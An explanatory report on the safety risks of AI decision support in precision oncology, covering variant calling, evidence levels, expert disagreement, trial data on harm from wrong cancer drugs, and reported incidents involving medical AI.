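# Safety risks of AI decision support in cancer care: errors in gene-variant and treatment recommendations

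## From tumour DNA to treatment recommendation, and where AI is used

In precision oncology, doctors choose a cancer treatment based on the genetic changes in the patient's tumour. A laboratory sequences the tumour's DNA, specialists work out which changes matter, and a doctor looks for a drug that acts on one of them. AI decision support software may find the changes, predict their effects, grade the evidence about them, or propose a drug.

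Much of the interest in such software comes from a shortage of expert time. In Japan, insurance covers broad tumour sequencing only if the case is reviewed by a molecular tumour board, a meeting of specialists who interpret a patient's tumour genetics and recommend treatment. *A prospective study comparing highly qualified Molecular Tumor Boards with AI-powered software* (Bando, Naito and colleagues, 2024) reports that these boards typically meet once a week after 35 hours of preparation, and that Japan can handle only about 1,800 cases a month.

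### From a biopsy to a list of variants

A hypothetical patient has advanced adenocarcinoma of the lung and has not yet been treated. A pathologist confirms the diagnosis under the microscope and estimates what share of the cells in the biopsy are cancer cells, because biopsies also contain normal tissue. The laboratory then extracts the DNA and sequences it, usually for a panel of up to a few hundred genes with known links to cancer. Larger tests sequence the exome, the protein-coding part of the genome, and some also sequence RNA, which shows how active each gene is. Software aligns millions of short DNA fragments ("reads") with a reference human genome, and a program called a variant caller lists the differences, known as variants.

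The caller also gives the allele frequency, the share of reads at that position that carry the variant. Cells have two copies of most genes, and a cancer mutation often alters only one. So if 60% of the cells in the biopsy are cancer cells, about 30% of reads should show the mutation, or 150 out of 500. If only 10% are cancer cells, the figure drops to 25 out of 500, which is much closer to the machine's error rate. Mutations that arise in the tumour are called somatic variants. A germline variant, which the patient inherited and carries in every cell, usually appears in about half the reads, whatever the share of cancer cells. Laboratories can tell the two apart more reliably by also sequencing the patient's blood.

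This patient's list includes EGFR L858R. EGFR is the gene for a receptor on the cell surface that passes growth signals into the cell. L858R means that a single altered DNA letter has replaced leucine (L) with arginine (R) at position 858 of the protein. The altered receptor stays switched on without an outside signal, so the cell keeps dividing.

### Drivers, passengers and variants nobody understands

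L858R is a driver mutation, one that helps the cancer grow. Most of the other mutations on the list are passengers, which do not help the tumour grow. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *A Milestone for Precision Oncology* (2021), most tumours contain dozens of mutations and only a few are drivers. Wider tests produce longer lists. In *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data* (Rieke, de Bortoli and colleagues, 2022), exome and RNA tests found a median of 309 abnormalities per patient, mostly unusual gene activity. Specialists in Heidelberg and Berlin kept a median of four per patient as possible guides to choosing a drug.

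How often a gene is mutated across tumours helps to distinguish driver mutations from passengers. In 37,763 lung cancer samples pooled by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), the most frequently mutated genes include TP53, KRAS, EGFR and STK11. The kind of gene matters as much. An oncogene promotes cancer when a mutation activates it, while a tumour suppressor restrains growth, so a mutation that disables it helps the cancer. A mutation that cuts the protein short is therefore a likely driver in the suppressor TP53, but in the oncogene EGFR it would usually just disable the gene.

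Many variants fit neither category. A rare change that no laboratory has tested is a variant of uncertain significance, meaning that its effect is not known well enough to act on. Dukda, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing pathogenic germline variant diagnosis rates in precision medicine*, attribute the large number of inherited variants that remain in this category to a lack of laboratory tests of function. The same shortage affects tumour variants.

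A driver variant is also not always actionable. A variant is actionable if evidence supports choosing or avoiding a particular drug. TP53 mutations drive many lung cancers, but most of these mutations have no matching drug.

### Evidence levels and knowledge bases

Specialists grade the link between a variant and a drug by how well studies support it. The two dominant scales in the United States are a 2017 guideline known as AMP/ASCO/CAP, after the initials of the three professional bodies for pathologists and oncologists that issued it, and the scale used by OncoKB, an expert-curated database, or knowledge base, at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. The table takes the AMP/ASCO/CAP tiers from *Comprehensive tumor molecular profile analysis in clinical practice* and the OncoKB levels from *Comprehensive Molecular Profiling of Colorectal Cancer With Situs Inversus Totalis*. The rows match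 only roughly because the two scales divide the evidence in slightly different places.

| Evidence for the link between variant and drug | AMP/ASCO/CAP | OncoKB |
|---|---|---|
| The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug for this cancer with this variant | Tier I, level A | Level 1 |
| Professional guidelines recommend it for this cancer | Tier I, level A | Level 2 |
| Strong clinical studies in this cancer, short of standard care | Tier I, level B | Level 3A |
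| Evidence from another cancer type, or a drug still in trials | Tier II, level C | Level 3B |
| Laboratory or other biological evidence | Tier II, level D | Level 4 |
| Unknown significance | Tier III | no drug level |
| Benign or likely benign | Tier IV | no drug level |
| The variant makes the drug fail | same tiers | R1, R2 |

EGFR L858R in lung cancer is in the top row. People get confused because each level applies to a combination of variant, cancer type and drug, not to the variant alone. OncoKB's *Data Release v4.18* (2024) raised KRAS G12C in colorectal cancer to Level 1, the highest level, for adagrasib plus cetuximab. The same entry keeps KRAS G12C at R1, the stronger resistance grade, for cetuximab without a partner such as adagrasib.

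The FDA's *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for OncoKB* describes how people assign the database's evidence levels. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and clinical fellows read the literature and enter their assessments. Senior scientists review every entry, and a committee of the hospital's attending physicians governs the evidence levels. If the committee cannot agree on a change, even after outside advice, the level stays the same. In October 2021 the FDA recognised part of the database as a source of valid scientific evidence. The recognition covers the classification of drivers and their levels by tumour type, but not the lists of matching drugs, which are the part a treatment-recommending program needs most.

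OncoKB first covered somatic variants and recently added inherited (germline) ones. *Data Release v6.0* (2025) added 2,649 harmful or probably harmful germline variants in 109 genes, and *Data Release v7.1* (2026) added the first links between these variants and standard-of-care drugs, fifty at Level 1 and seven at Level 2.

Among the other knowledge bases, CIViC is open, and volunteers write its entries under the supervision of expert editors. The Molecular Oncology Almanac, from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and the Broad Institute, is also free to use and includes software that ranks a patient's variants. The commercial CKB has the broadest coverage of the group by the count of its owner, Genomenon, which reported more than 49,000 variants in over 2,200 genes in October 2025. The contents of these knowledge bases overlap less than one would hope, which is a problem when researchers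 treat one of them as the source of correct answers for testing a model.

### The drug and the board

For an untreated patient with L858R, the knowledge bases point to osimertinib, a tablet that blocks the mutant receptor and that the FDA approved for this use in 2018. Newer options add chemotherapy to osimertinib or replace it with amivantamab plus lazertinib. The laboratory puts all this in one row of its report. The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Molecular Biomarker Report* template (2025) has columns for tier, variant, type of alteration, allele frequency, level of evidence and targeted therapy, so a busy oncologist might read only that row.

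The Jackson Laboratory's *Assessing Biomarker Testing Results to Inform Treatment* (2026) sets out the further questions that molecular tumour boards work through. They check whether the drug acts on this gene or only on something near it in the same signalling pathway, and whether the effect of this exact variant fits the drug's mechanism. Some test reports list a drug because of the gene, with no data on the variant itself, and a drug that inhibits a pathway may do nothing if the variant has already shut that pathway down. Boards also look for a second mutation that would cancel the benefit. The classic example is EGFR T790M, which makes tumours resistant to the older EGFR drugs but not to osimertinib. Boards also consider information that sequencing does not provide, such as earlier treatments, other illnesses, the side effects the patient is willing to accept, and whether a suitable trial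 is open within reach.

For a new patient with L858R, all of this takes minutes, and many hospitals would not convene a board. Japan has introduced a fast track for patients whose only recommendations have the top evidence grade and who show no sign of hereditary cancer. The decision is harder if, a few years later, the L858R patient's tumour has grown despite osimertinib, a second biopsy shows several new variants, and the candidate drugs come from the lower half of the table. Boards exist mainly for this situation, as do most of the AI systems that propose treatments.

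### Four kinds of AI in the chain

Variant callers and effect predictors work at the start of the chain, and laboratories use both routinely. Many callers now use machine learning to separate real variants from sequencing errors. Effect predictors estimate how likely a variant is to damage the protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, from 2023, does this for changes that swap one amino acid for another, such as L858R, using predicted protein structures and the frequency of variants in humans and other primates. Dukda and colleagues warn that predictors as a group wrongly flag many harmless variants and that AlphaMissense's accuracy varies from gene to gene, which is why a score counts as one piece of evidence among several.

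A large language model (language model for short) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and writes recommendations in ordinary language. To grade a variant, it takes the variant and the cancer type, and sometimes the relevant papers, and returns a tier or a judgement such as "probably a driver". In 2025 a group in Taiwan tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on this task. Newer models have since replaced all three.

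Other researchers ask language models to recommend the treatment itself. In a 2023 experiment at the Charité hospital in Berlin, researchers gave four models, including ChatGPT, the tumour mutations of ten fictional patients and asked for treatment options.

Agents are language models that can take steps on their own before they answer, such as running a search or querying a database. A group in Dresden published one in 2025 that ran on GPT-4 and could look up variants in OncoKB, search the medical literature and analyse scans. *Tumour board–inspired AI system improves interpretation of oncology guidelines*, in Oncology News, describes another design, which splits the work among several agents. Some find the relevant guideline, some extract the key passages and some write the answer.

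As of late 2026, the systems built on language models in this field are research tools, although doctors can still type a mutation into a public chatbot. QA Commons, from the Japanese company Genomedia, may be the closest to a finished product for tumour boards. It matches a patient's variants against a curated database of drugs, approvals and trials. At the end of 2024, Bando and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, described it as still in development and said a formal performance study of 100 cases would follow. Hitachi and two partner organisations are also still validating a system for the same Japanese boards.

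### How often the experts disagree

One way to judge any of these systems is to compare its answer with an expert's, but this works only to the extent that experts agree with each other. Several groups have measured that agreement by giving different people the same variants.

On the grading of single variants the early results were poor. Sirohi, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Interrater Agreement of Variant Classification*, sent 51 variants to 20 participants at ten institutions and asked for a classification under the 2017 guideline. They scored agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

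κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of variants on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The participants' kappa was 0.35. Assuming, for illustration, that chance alone would give 40% agreement, this means they agreed on about 61% of variants. After everyone saw a summary of the others' classifications and some extra information on each variant, kappa rose to 0.7, or about 82% agreement on the same assumption. Much of the disagreement therefore came from people working with different information. Inexperience probably played a role too, since only three of those who answered a follow-up survey had used the guideline in practice.

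*Assessments of Somatic Variant Classification* (Li, Cottrell and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger exercise in which 134 participants classified 11 variants from four cancer cases. By then, 71% of surveyed respondents had adopted the guideline in some form. Participants mostly agreed on whether a variant mattered, but less often on how much. On average, 86% chose the right broad class (clinically significant, uncertain or benign), but only 59% of responses matched the intended answer on both the tier and the finer category, and only 39% did for the hardest item.

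Agreement between whole tumour boards varies similarly, mostly because some cases are harder than others. *Multicenter comparison of Molecular Tumor Boards in the Netherlands* (Koopman, Groen and colleagues, 2021) found 86% agreement among eight Dutch boards on which alteration to target in ten cases, which averaged 2.6 alterations each. An earlier comparison by Rieke's group found 40% agreement on cases with eight alterations per patient.

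The Heidelberg and Berlin boards received identical data on 40 patients, with hundreds of abnormalities per patient, and the treatments they proposed overlapped by 66%. That is better than it sounds for patients who had run out of standard options. But the overlap measure normally divides the number of shared options by the length of the shorter list, so extra suggestions from one board don't lower the score. The boards recommended 25 drug combinations between them, and both proposed only one of these. Patients who received a treatment that both boards had proposed lived longer than the others, but the comparison was not randomised, and the boards may simply have agreed more often on patients with better-understood tumours.

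Twelve leading hospitals in Japan each reviewed the same 50 simulated cases. Bando and colleagues report that the hospitals' recommendations matched a central expert consensus 62% of the time, with individual hospitals between 48% and 86%. Agreement was 88–100% where the evidence was strong and 18–30% where it was weak. Some hospitals' boards gave inconsistent recommendations for similar test results.

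QA Commons scored 84% against the same kind of consensus, and a prototype scored 87% on weak-evidence cases in a later test. National Cancer Center Japan also reported that AI outperformed the expert panels, especially where evidence was weak. But when evidence is weak, the reference answer is a committee's preference and is not based on patient outcomes. The planned 100-case study has a further problem because Genomedia will load the expert group's own list of matched therapies into the software beforehand, and the same group will write the reference answers.

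A percentage of agreement therefore means little unless we know how strong the evidence was in the cases. Missing osimertinib for L858R is an error by any standard, and a system that agrees with experts on only 60% of such cases is dangerous. But on the late-stage cases in the German study, a program that copied every list from the Heidelberg board would have scored 66% against Berlin.

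## How a wrong recommendation can harm a patient

A recommendation that differs from an expert panel's harms a patient only if a doctor acts on it. The patient may then get a drug that cannot work against the tumour, or one that shortens life, or may never hear of a drug that would have worked. Even if the next scan reveals the mistake, the cancer has had weeks to grow and the patient has endured side effects without benefit. A mistake about an inherited variant may harm the patient's children, brothers or sisters.

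A single wrong recommendation often causes several of these harms at once. Clinical trials give a fair idea of how serious the harm can be, because patients in some trials received the wrong drug before anyone knew it was wrong.

### A drug that can shorten life

Panitumumab is an antibody that blocks EGFR from outside the cell. Doctors use it and a similar antibody, cetuximab, to treat colorectal cancer. In a normal cell, EGFR switches on the KRAS protein, which passes the growth signal inwards. A mutation in KRAS or the similar gene NRAS (together called RAS) can keep the protein it encodes switched on regardless of EGFR, so blocking EGFR no longer stops the signal.

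In the PRIME trial, researchers gave FOLFOX chemotherapy to patients with previously untreated metastatic colorectal cancer and randomly assigned half of them to also receive panitumumab. They later grouped the patients by RAS status. Among the 548 with a RAS mutation, median survival (the point by which half had died) was 15.6 months with panitumumab and 19.2 months without it, according to the drug's US label (Amgen, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, last revised in 2025). Patients on panitumumab died at a rate about 25% higher (hazard ratio 1.25).

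There is strong evidence that panitumumab does not help patients with RAS mutations, and weaker evidence that adding it to FOLFOX makes them die sooner. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 1.02 to 1.55, so a very small effect would also fit the data. With longer follow-up the gap narrowed slightly, to 15.5 months of survival with panitumumab against 18.7 without it, according to *RAS Mutations Predict a Lack of Response*, a summary from the European Society for Medical Oncology. For patients with mutations in exon 2 of KRAS, the part of the gene where most of the mutations occur, Targeted Oncology gives a hazard ratio of 1.16 and a p-value of 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In a separate trial of panitumumab without chemotherapy, the 54 patients with RAS mutations lived about equally long with and without the drug.

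A drug that doesn't help a patient can still cause side effects. Among patients who received panitumumab with FOLFOX, 96% had skin reactions, and about a third had severe ones. Amgen also lists fatal infections among the complications.

As with cetuximab, the variant G12C is an exception. For tumours with this variant, the FDA has approved panitumumab with sotorasib, a drug that blocks the G12C protein, in patients who have already had the standard chemotherapies. In the trial behind that approval, tumours shrank in 26% of patients who took panitumumab with the full dose of sotorasib and in none on the comparison drugs. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 5.6 months against 2. The other half of the patients on the combination took a quarter of the sotorasib dose and had no significant delay in growth. The right recommendation therefore depends on the exact variant,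 the partner drug, its dose and the earlier treatment.

A combination of drugs can also harm patients even when each drug is a reasonable choice on its own. Bevacizumab, which blocks the growth of blood vessels, is a common treatment for colorectal cancer. When researchers added panitumumab to bevacizumab and chemotherapy, patients died sooner, and the share with severe, life-threatening or fatal side effects rose from 72% to 87%. Evidence for each drug alone is a poor guide to the effects of the pair, so software that relies on it could recommend a harmful combination.

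### The same mutation in a different cancer

BRAF is the next protein after KRAS in the same signalling chain. The V600E mutation keeps BRAF switched on and occurs in melanoma, lung cancer and colorectal cancer, among others. Vemurafenib is a tablet that blocks the mutant protein.

Chapman, Hauschild and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Survival with Vemurafenib in Melanoma with BRAF V600E Mutation*, compared vemurafenib with the chemotherapy drug dacarbazine in 675 patients. Kopetz, Desai and colleagues (2015), in *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib*, gave the same dose to 21 patients with colorectal cancer. The remaining rows of the table come from a review, *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC*. A response means the tumour shrank by a set amount on scans.

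| Cancer with a BRAF V600 mutation | Drug | Patients | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | vemurafenib | 219 | 48% |
| Lung | vemurafenib | 20 | 42% |
| Colorectal | vemurafenib | 21 | 5% |
| Colorectal | dabrafenib (another BRAF blocker) | 9 | 11% |
| Colorectal | encorafenib (another BRAF blocker) | 18 | 0% |
| Colorectal | encorafenib plus cetuximab | 220 | 19.5% |

The colorectal groups are small, and one response in 21 patients is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 24%, but three different drugs gave the same poor result. Kopetz and colleagues found about as much vemurafenib in the blood of colorectal patients as in patients with melanoma, so the colorectal patients were absorbing the drug. The cause is probably in the bowel tumour cells. *Targeting BRAF and RAS in Colorectal Cancer* describes laboratory work in which vemurafenib shut the pathway down in colorectal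 cells, but EGFR switched it back on by another route within 24 hours. That is why adding cetuximab, which blocks EGFR, helps.

A program that looked up V600E and ignored the cancer type would find excellent evidence for vemurafenib, but that evidence does not apply to colorectal cancer. In the trial by Kopetz and colleagues, which gave the drug to 21 patients with colorectal cancer, the median time until the cancer grew or the patient died was 2.1 months. Fifteen patients had at least one severe side effect, though not all of these came from the drug, and five developed new skin cancers, most of which surgeons could cut out. Median survival was 7.7 months and the first planned scan came after eight weeks, so a patient who learned from that scan that the drug had failed would have taken it for about a quarter of their remaining time. Most of these patients had already been through three or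 more treatments, and in 2015 they had few better options. A patient given vemurafenib today would also miss the encorafenib combination.

### An effective drug missed

The melanoma trial also shows how overlooking a mutation can harm a patient. The patients who received dacarbazine were in roughly the same position as someone whose V600E mutation was missing from the report. After six months, 64% of them were alive, compared with 84% of those on vemurafenib. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 1.6 months on dacarbazine and 5.3 months on vemurafenib. The follow-up was short because the benefit was so large that the trial's monitoring board recommended offering vemurafenib to everyone in the trial, an option that patients with an overlooked mutation don't get.

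PRIME shows the same thing for panitumumab. In the 512 patients without a RAS mutation, median survival was 25.8 months with the drug and 20.2 months without it. A program that mistook a harmless KRAS variant for an activating one would deny such a patient the drug, shortening survival by about 5.6 months. Giving the drug to a patient with a RAS mutation shortens survival by about 3.6 months. These are differences between subgroup medians, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that software that rules out drugs whenever it is in doubt is not automatically safer.

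Software can also harm a patient's relatives if it misclassifies an inherited variant. Suppose a tumour test finds a harmful variant in BRCA2, a gene involved in DNA repair, in about half the reads. The variant may support treatment with a PARP inhibitor, a drug that exploits the repair defect, and software could recommend that correctly while treating the variant as somatic, meaning acquired rather than inherited. The patient would get the right drug, but nobody would tell the family that they might carry the variant. If it is inherited, each child and each sibling has a 50% chance of carrying it, and carriers can choose closer screening or preventive surgery. If software instead labels a harmless inherited variant as harmful, a relative may have healthy organs removed unnecessarily.

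### From error rates to patients

Error rates from laboratory tests of AI systems do not translate directly into harm, because a doctor stands between the software and the patient. A simple estimate is:

patients treated on a wrong recommendation = cases × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

As an illustration, if the software makes errors in 10% of 1,000 cases and doctors catch 80% of those 100 errors before treatment starts, 20 patients get the wrong treatment. If doctors catch only 60%, the number doubles to 40. At Japan's capacity of about 1,800 cases a month, a 10% error rate with 80% of errors caught would mean 432 patients a year getting the wrong treatment.

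A weakness of the formula is that the error rate and the share of errors doctors catch are not independent. Suppose 70 of the 100 errors are glaring and doctors catch 95% of them, while 30 are subtle and doctors catch 45%. Doctors then catch 80% overall, and 20 patients get the wrong treatment: 3.5 from the glaring errors and 16.5 from the subtle ones. If a better model makes none of the glaring errors, its error rate falls from 10% to 3%. That would look like a large improvement in a published test, but the number of patients treated wrongly falls only from 20 to 16.5.

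The severity of the mistake matters even more. The table applies the trial results to the 20 patients, assuming that all of them suffer the same mistake. Multiplying a difference between medians by the number of patients gives a rough idea of the scale of the harm.

| Mistake that reaches 20 patients | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Cetuximab in place of panitumumab, for a tumour that either can treat | none measurable |
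| Panitumumab added to FOLFOX despite a RAS mutation | 72 months of life in total |
| Panitumumab left out although the tumour has no RAS mutation | 112 months of life in total |
| Vemurafenib left out in melanoma with V600E | 4 more deaths within six months |

The first row is based on a trial of 1,010 patients, in which median survival was 10.4 months on panitumumab and 10.0 months on cetuximab. A test that measures agreement with an expert panel could count swapping one drug for the other as a mistake, just like the other three.

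The estimate also leaves out two things. The first is how often doctors choose wrong drugs without software. If they would have done so for 30 of the 1,000 patients, a system that reduces the number to 20 is an improvement. The second is that software repeats its errors. A tired oncologist who confuses two variants harms one patient, but the same error in a program will affect every patient with that variant, in every hospital that uses it.

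### Documented cases

As of early December 2026, the main incident databases, published counts of reports to the FDA, and lawsuits covered by news outlets show no confirmed case of an AI system harming a patient by choosing the wrong cancer drug.

The AI Incident Database's page for cancer patients as a harmed group has one entry, on unsafe recommendations by IBM's Watson for Oncology. Morris (2018) reported in Fortune that these recommendations harmed no patients.

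The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes a case of real harm, but the error was about diagnosis. According to OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), ChatGPT told a 37-year-old Irish man who asked about a sore throat that cancer was unlikely. He put off seeing a doctor, and months later learned that he had late-stage oesophageal cancer. The monitor's totals need careful interpretation because the OECD uses the word "incident" loosely. For example, OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) is listed as an incident but concerns an experiment with Spanish doctors.

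Reports to the FDA are more numerous, with at least 1,401 about devices that use AI between 2021 and October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). The published accounts of these reports contain almost nothing about drug choice. A 2023 analysis summarised by AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, found that 69% of the reports on machine-learning devices involved mammography, and most described near misses. The reports also can't be used to assign blame, because they may be incomplete and the FDA does not intend them to establish causes, as Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* points out.

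Lawsuits over medical AI have begun to appear, though they concern conditions other than cancer. Two people who had strokes are suing over a surgical navigation system that uses AI. In July 2026 a Florida man who had a blood clot in his lung sued OpenAI over advice that he claims nearly killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) covers a suit by the family of a woman with epilepsy. This case is the most relevant to cancer treatment because it involves a patient changing a prescribed drug after talking to a chatbot.

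### Why such harm is hard to see

The record may be empty because few hospitals use these systems to choose drugs. But some use happens where no regulator would hear of it. *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026) describes open-source programs that patients and carers can run themselves. Regulators have cleared none of them, and some rank therapies from a tumour's genetic data. Flinn reports that most people still use AI for chores such as forms and scheduling. If a program's ranking led to a patient taking the wrong drug, it is unclear who would report it.

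The larger reason is that patients with advanced cancer often get worse on the right drug too. Suppose that 2% of the people taking vemurafenib for a BRAF mutation should not be on it, and that the drug fails to shrink the tumour in 95% of them. It also fails in 52% of the patients who should be on it, going by the melanoma trial. If a patient's tumour doesn't shrink, the chance that the prescription was a mistake is

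0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.52) ≈ 0.036

or about one in 28. An oncologist who sees a vemurafenib failure has little reason to go back and check the recommendation.

Comparing groups of patients takes large numbers. To plan a trial that compares survival in two equal groups, statisticians use this approximation:

deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

Detecting a hazard ratio of 1.25, the size of the harm in PRIME, takes about 630 deaths if the risk of a false alarm is 5% and the chance of detecting a real difference is 80%. Twenty wrongly treated patients spread over a dozen hospitals would be too few to reveal the harm this way.

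Panitumumab is another example. The FDA first approved it in 2006, when the known problem was mutations in exon 2 of KRAS. In September 2013, an analysis of the PRIME trial extended the problem to rarer RAS mutations. Researchers found one of these mutations in 17% of 620 patients whose tumours had passed the exon 2 test. Doctors could not have identified these patients at the bedside, and finding them took a randomised trial and a second round of sequencing.

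When a program fails to recommend a drug that would have helped, the harm is even harder to trace, because there is no bad reaction to report. The patient receives ordinary chemotherapy, the chart looks normal, and the doctor has signed the prescription. If the patient's daughter inherits a misclassified variant and develops ovarian cancer ten years later, her doctors at another hospital are unlikely to check how the program classified it in her father's tumour.

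## Errors in reading mutations and predicting their effects

Some wrong prescriptions result from errors made before anyone considers a drug. The list of variants may contain a mutation that the cancer cells don't have, or software may misjudge what a real mutation does. Oncologists and tumour boards usually see only the finished report, so they can reason correctly from it and still choose the wrong treatment.

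### How a variant caller works

Variant-calling software must distinguish mutations from sequencing errors. Suppose a laboratory reads each position of an exome 100 times, and only 10% of the cells in the biopsy are cancer cells. A mutation in one of the two copies of a gene will then appear in about 5 reads. If each read also has a 1% chance of showing the same wrong letter at a given position, that letter will appear in five or more reads at about one position in 270. An exome has about 30 million positions, so a program that accepted any altered letter found in at least five reads would report about 110,000 false mutations.

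Besides counting the reads that show a variant, callers therefore check how likely it is that the sequencer misread each letter, whether the read might belong elsewhere in the genome, and whether the variant appears on both strands of the DNA. The best check is a comparison with the patient's own healthy tissue or blood. If the same letter appears there, it is probably an inherited variant or a recurring error, and the caller drops it.

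Many laboratories sequence only the tumour. A 2025 review, *Detecting likely germline variants during tumor-based molecular profiling*, calls paired sequencing of tumour and normal tissue the gold standard but says that the cost and the need for an extra sample limit its use. Tumour-only callers must rely on databases instead. *Improved tumor-only variant calling and mutation burden estimation with VarNet-T* (Krishnamachari, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such caller. VarNet-T first lists the places where the tumour's reads differ from the reference genome. It then removes variants found in gnomAD or dbSNP, two large databases of inherited variation, and errors that recur in a set of normal samples. Finally, it arranges the reads around each remaining candidate as a grid of numbers, from which a neural network predicts whether the variant is somatic. The researchers trained the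 network on more than 300 tumours for which they also had normal tissue.

The developers compared VarNet-T with other callers on ten tumour genomes from five cancer types that were not in its training data. They scored each caller by the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the caller finds every real mutation and reports no false ones. VarNet-T scored 0.69. Mutect2, a widely used caller, and Google's DeepSomatic both scored 0.13 when run without normal tissue data.

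All the callers were less accurate on mutations that appeared in under a fifth of reads, and on small insertions and deletions. On one melanoma cell line, VarNet-T's score for insertions and deletions was 0.10. These errors matter because doctors often prescribe osimertinib for a small deletion in EGFR, as they do for L858R. The scores exaggerate the danger for familiar mutations, because they cover whole genomes, whereas hospital panels read a few hundred genes much more deeply and laboratories often check well-known sites separately.

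### Inherited variants that pass for tumour mutations

Without normal tissue, the allele frequency offers a clue, because an inherited variant usually appears in 40–60% of reads. The clue fails if the cancer cells have lost one of their two copies of the gene, which often happens with tumour suppressors. If a share p of the cells in the biopsy are cancer cells, and these have kept only the mutated copy, the frequencies are:

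inherited variant: 1 / (2 − p)

tumour mutation: p / (2 − p)

If 60% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and those cells have kept only the mutated copy of a gene, an inherited variant appears in 71% of reads and a tumour mutation in 43%. A rule that treats only variants found in 40% to 60% of reads as inherited would misclassify both. According to the 2026 review *Sequencing approaches in hereditary cancer testing*, tumour-only sequencing misses a significant number of inherited variants, and patients need a separate test to confirm that a variant is inherited.

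A harmless inherited variant can also lead to the wrong drug if software counts it as a tumour mutation. Doctors often recommend immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the cancer, when the tumour mutation burden is at least 10 mutations per million DNA letters. If a panel reads 1.2 million letters and the tumour has 8 mutations, the burden is 6.7 per million. If the software fails to filter out five rare inherited variants, the count rises to 13, or 10.8 per million, and the patient appears to qualify for immunotherapy.

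Krishnamachari and colleagues measured how often variant callers put a tumour on the wrong side of the mutation burden threshold, using 1,000 tumours of ten types. They took the burden calculated with normal tissue as the correct answer. VarNet-T misclassified 5% of the tumours, and the next best caller made about three times as many mistakes. VarNet-T's error rate was 13% in the cancer type where it did worst.

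The filter works only if the databases include people like the patient. Suppose one person in 200 in a population carries a harmless variant. A database with 5,000 people from that population almost certainly lists the variant. If it has only 50, there is a 78% chance that the variant is missing, and a tumour-only test may then report it as a mutation. Dukda and colleagues note that most variants in these databases used to come from people of European origin and that many groups are still under-represented. *Inflation of tumor mutation burden by tumor-only sequencing in under-represented groups* (Asmann, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) linked tumour-only testing to inflated mutation counts in these groups. VarNet-T has the problem too. Among the 784 patients whose ancestry the researchers knew, it sorted tumours by mutation burden most accurately in those of European ancestry.

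Sequencing a patient's normal tissue removes most of this bias, because the laboratory no longer has to guess from other people's genomes which variants the patient inherited.

### Mutations from ageing blood cells

Stem cells in the bone marrow collect mutations as people age. In clonal haematopoiesis, one of these cells multiplies faster than its neighbours until a noticeable share of the blood carries its mutations. Most people who have it never develop leukaemia. The review *Cellular origins and evolutionary dynamics of plasma cfDNA in solid tumors* cites a study of 12,380 people that found it in about 1% of those under 50 and 10% of those over 65. A study of 8,810 cancer patients found it in 25%.

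Blood-cell mutations get into cancer tests because tumours contain blood cells. Another review, *Clonal hematopoiesis of indeterminate potential and cancer immunotherapy*, reports on 17,469 patients whose tumour and blood were both sequenced. If laboratories had sequenced only the tumour, they would have attributed at least one blood-cell mutation to it in 5.2% of these patients. Databases list nearly half of the misattributed mutations as oncogenic or likely oncogenic.

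The confusion is worse in liquid biopsies, which test for tumour DNA in blood plasma, because dying white blood cells release DNA there too. In *Association of Clonal Hematopoiesis in DNA Repair Genes With Prostate Cancer Plasma*, Jensen, Konnick and colleagues (2020) sequenced both plasma and whole blood from 69 men with advanced prostate cancer, looking for harmful variants in DNA repair genes, which make a patient eligible for PARP inhibitors. Of the 23 variants they found, 8 came from blood cells. Testing plasma alone would have wrongly qualified 7 of the 69 men for these drugs.

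A commercial laboratory had already recommended a PARP inhibitor for one of these patients, a 76-year-old man, after testing only his plasma and finding a BRCA2 variant. The variant appeared in 3% of the DNA fragments from both his plasma and his blood cells. It came from his blood cells, so it gave no reason to expect the drug to work on the cancer. Jensen and colleagues don't say whether he took it. As far as the paper shows, no AI was involved in the recommendation, but a program given only that laboratory report could not have detected the mistake.

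Allele frequency is a poor guide to a variant's origin here too. Another man in the study had an ATM variant in 78% of his plasma DNA, which looked like an abundant tumour mutation, but the variant was also in 65% of the DNA from his blood cells.

A much larger study, *Characterization of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Variants as of Tumor or Clonal Hematopoiesis*, covers 16,812 patients. It comes from Caris Life Sciences, which has an interest in the result because it sells a test that sequences plasma and white blood cells separately. The right-hand column of the table shows what could go wrong if a laboratory mistook a variant from clonal hematopoiesis for one from the tumour.

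| Gene | Share of plasma variants that came from blood cells | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| BRCA2 | 39% | PARP inhibitor for a tumour without the defect |
| CHEK2 | 37.9% | same |
| BRCA1 | 27.4% | same |
| ATM | 20.1% | same |
| NRAS | 7.3% | panitumumab or cetuximab withheld |
| BRAF | 5.8% | BRAF blocker for a tumour without the mutation |
| KRAS | 2.1% | panitumumab or cetuximab withheld |
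| EGFR | 2.1% | osimertinib for a tumour without the mutation |

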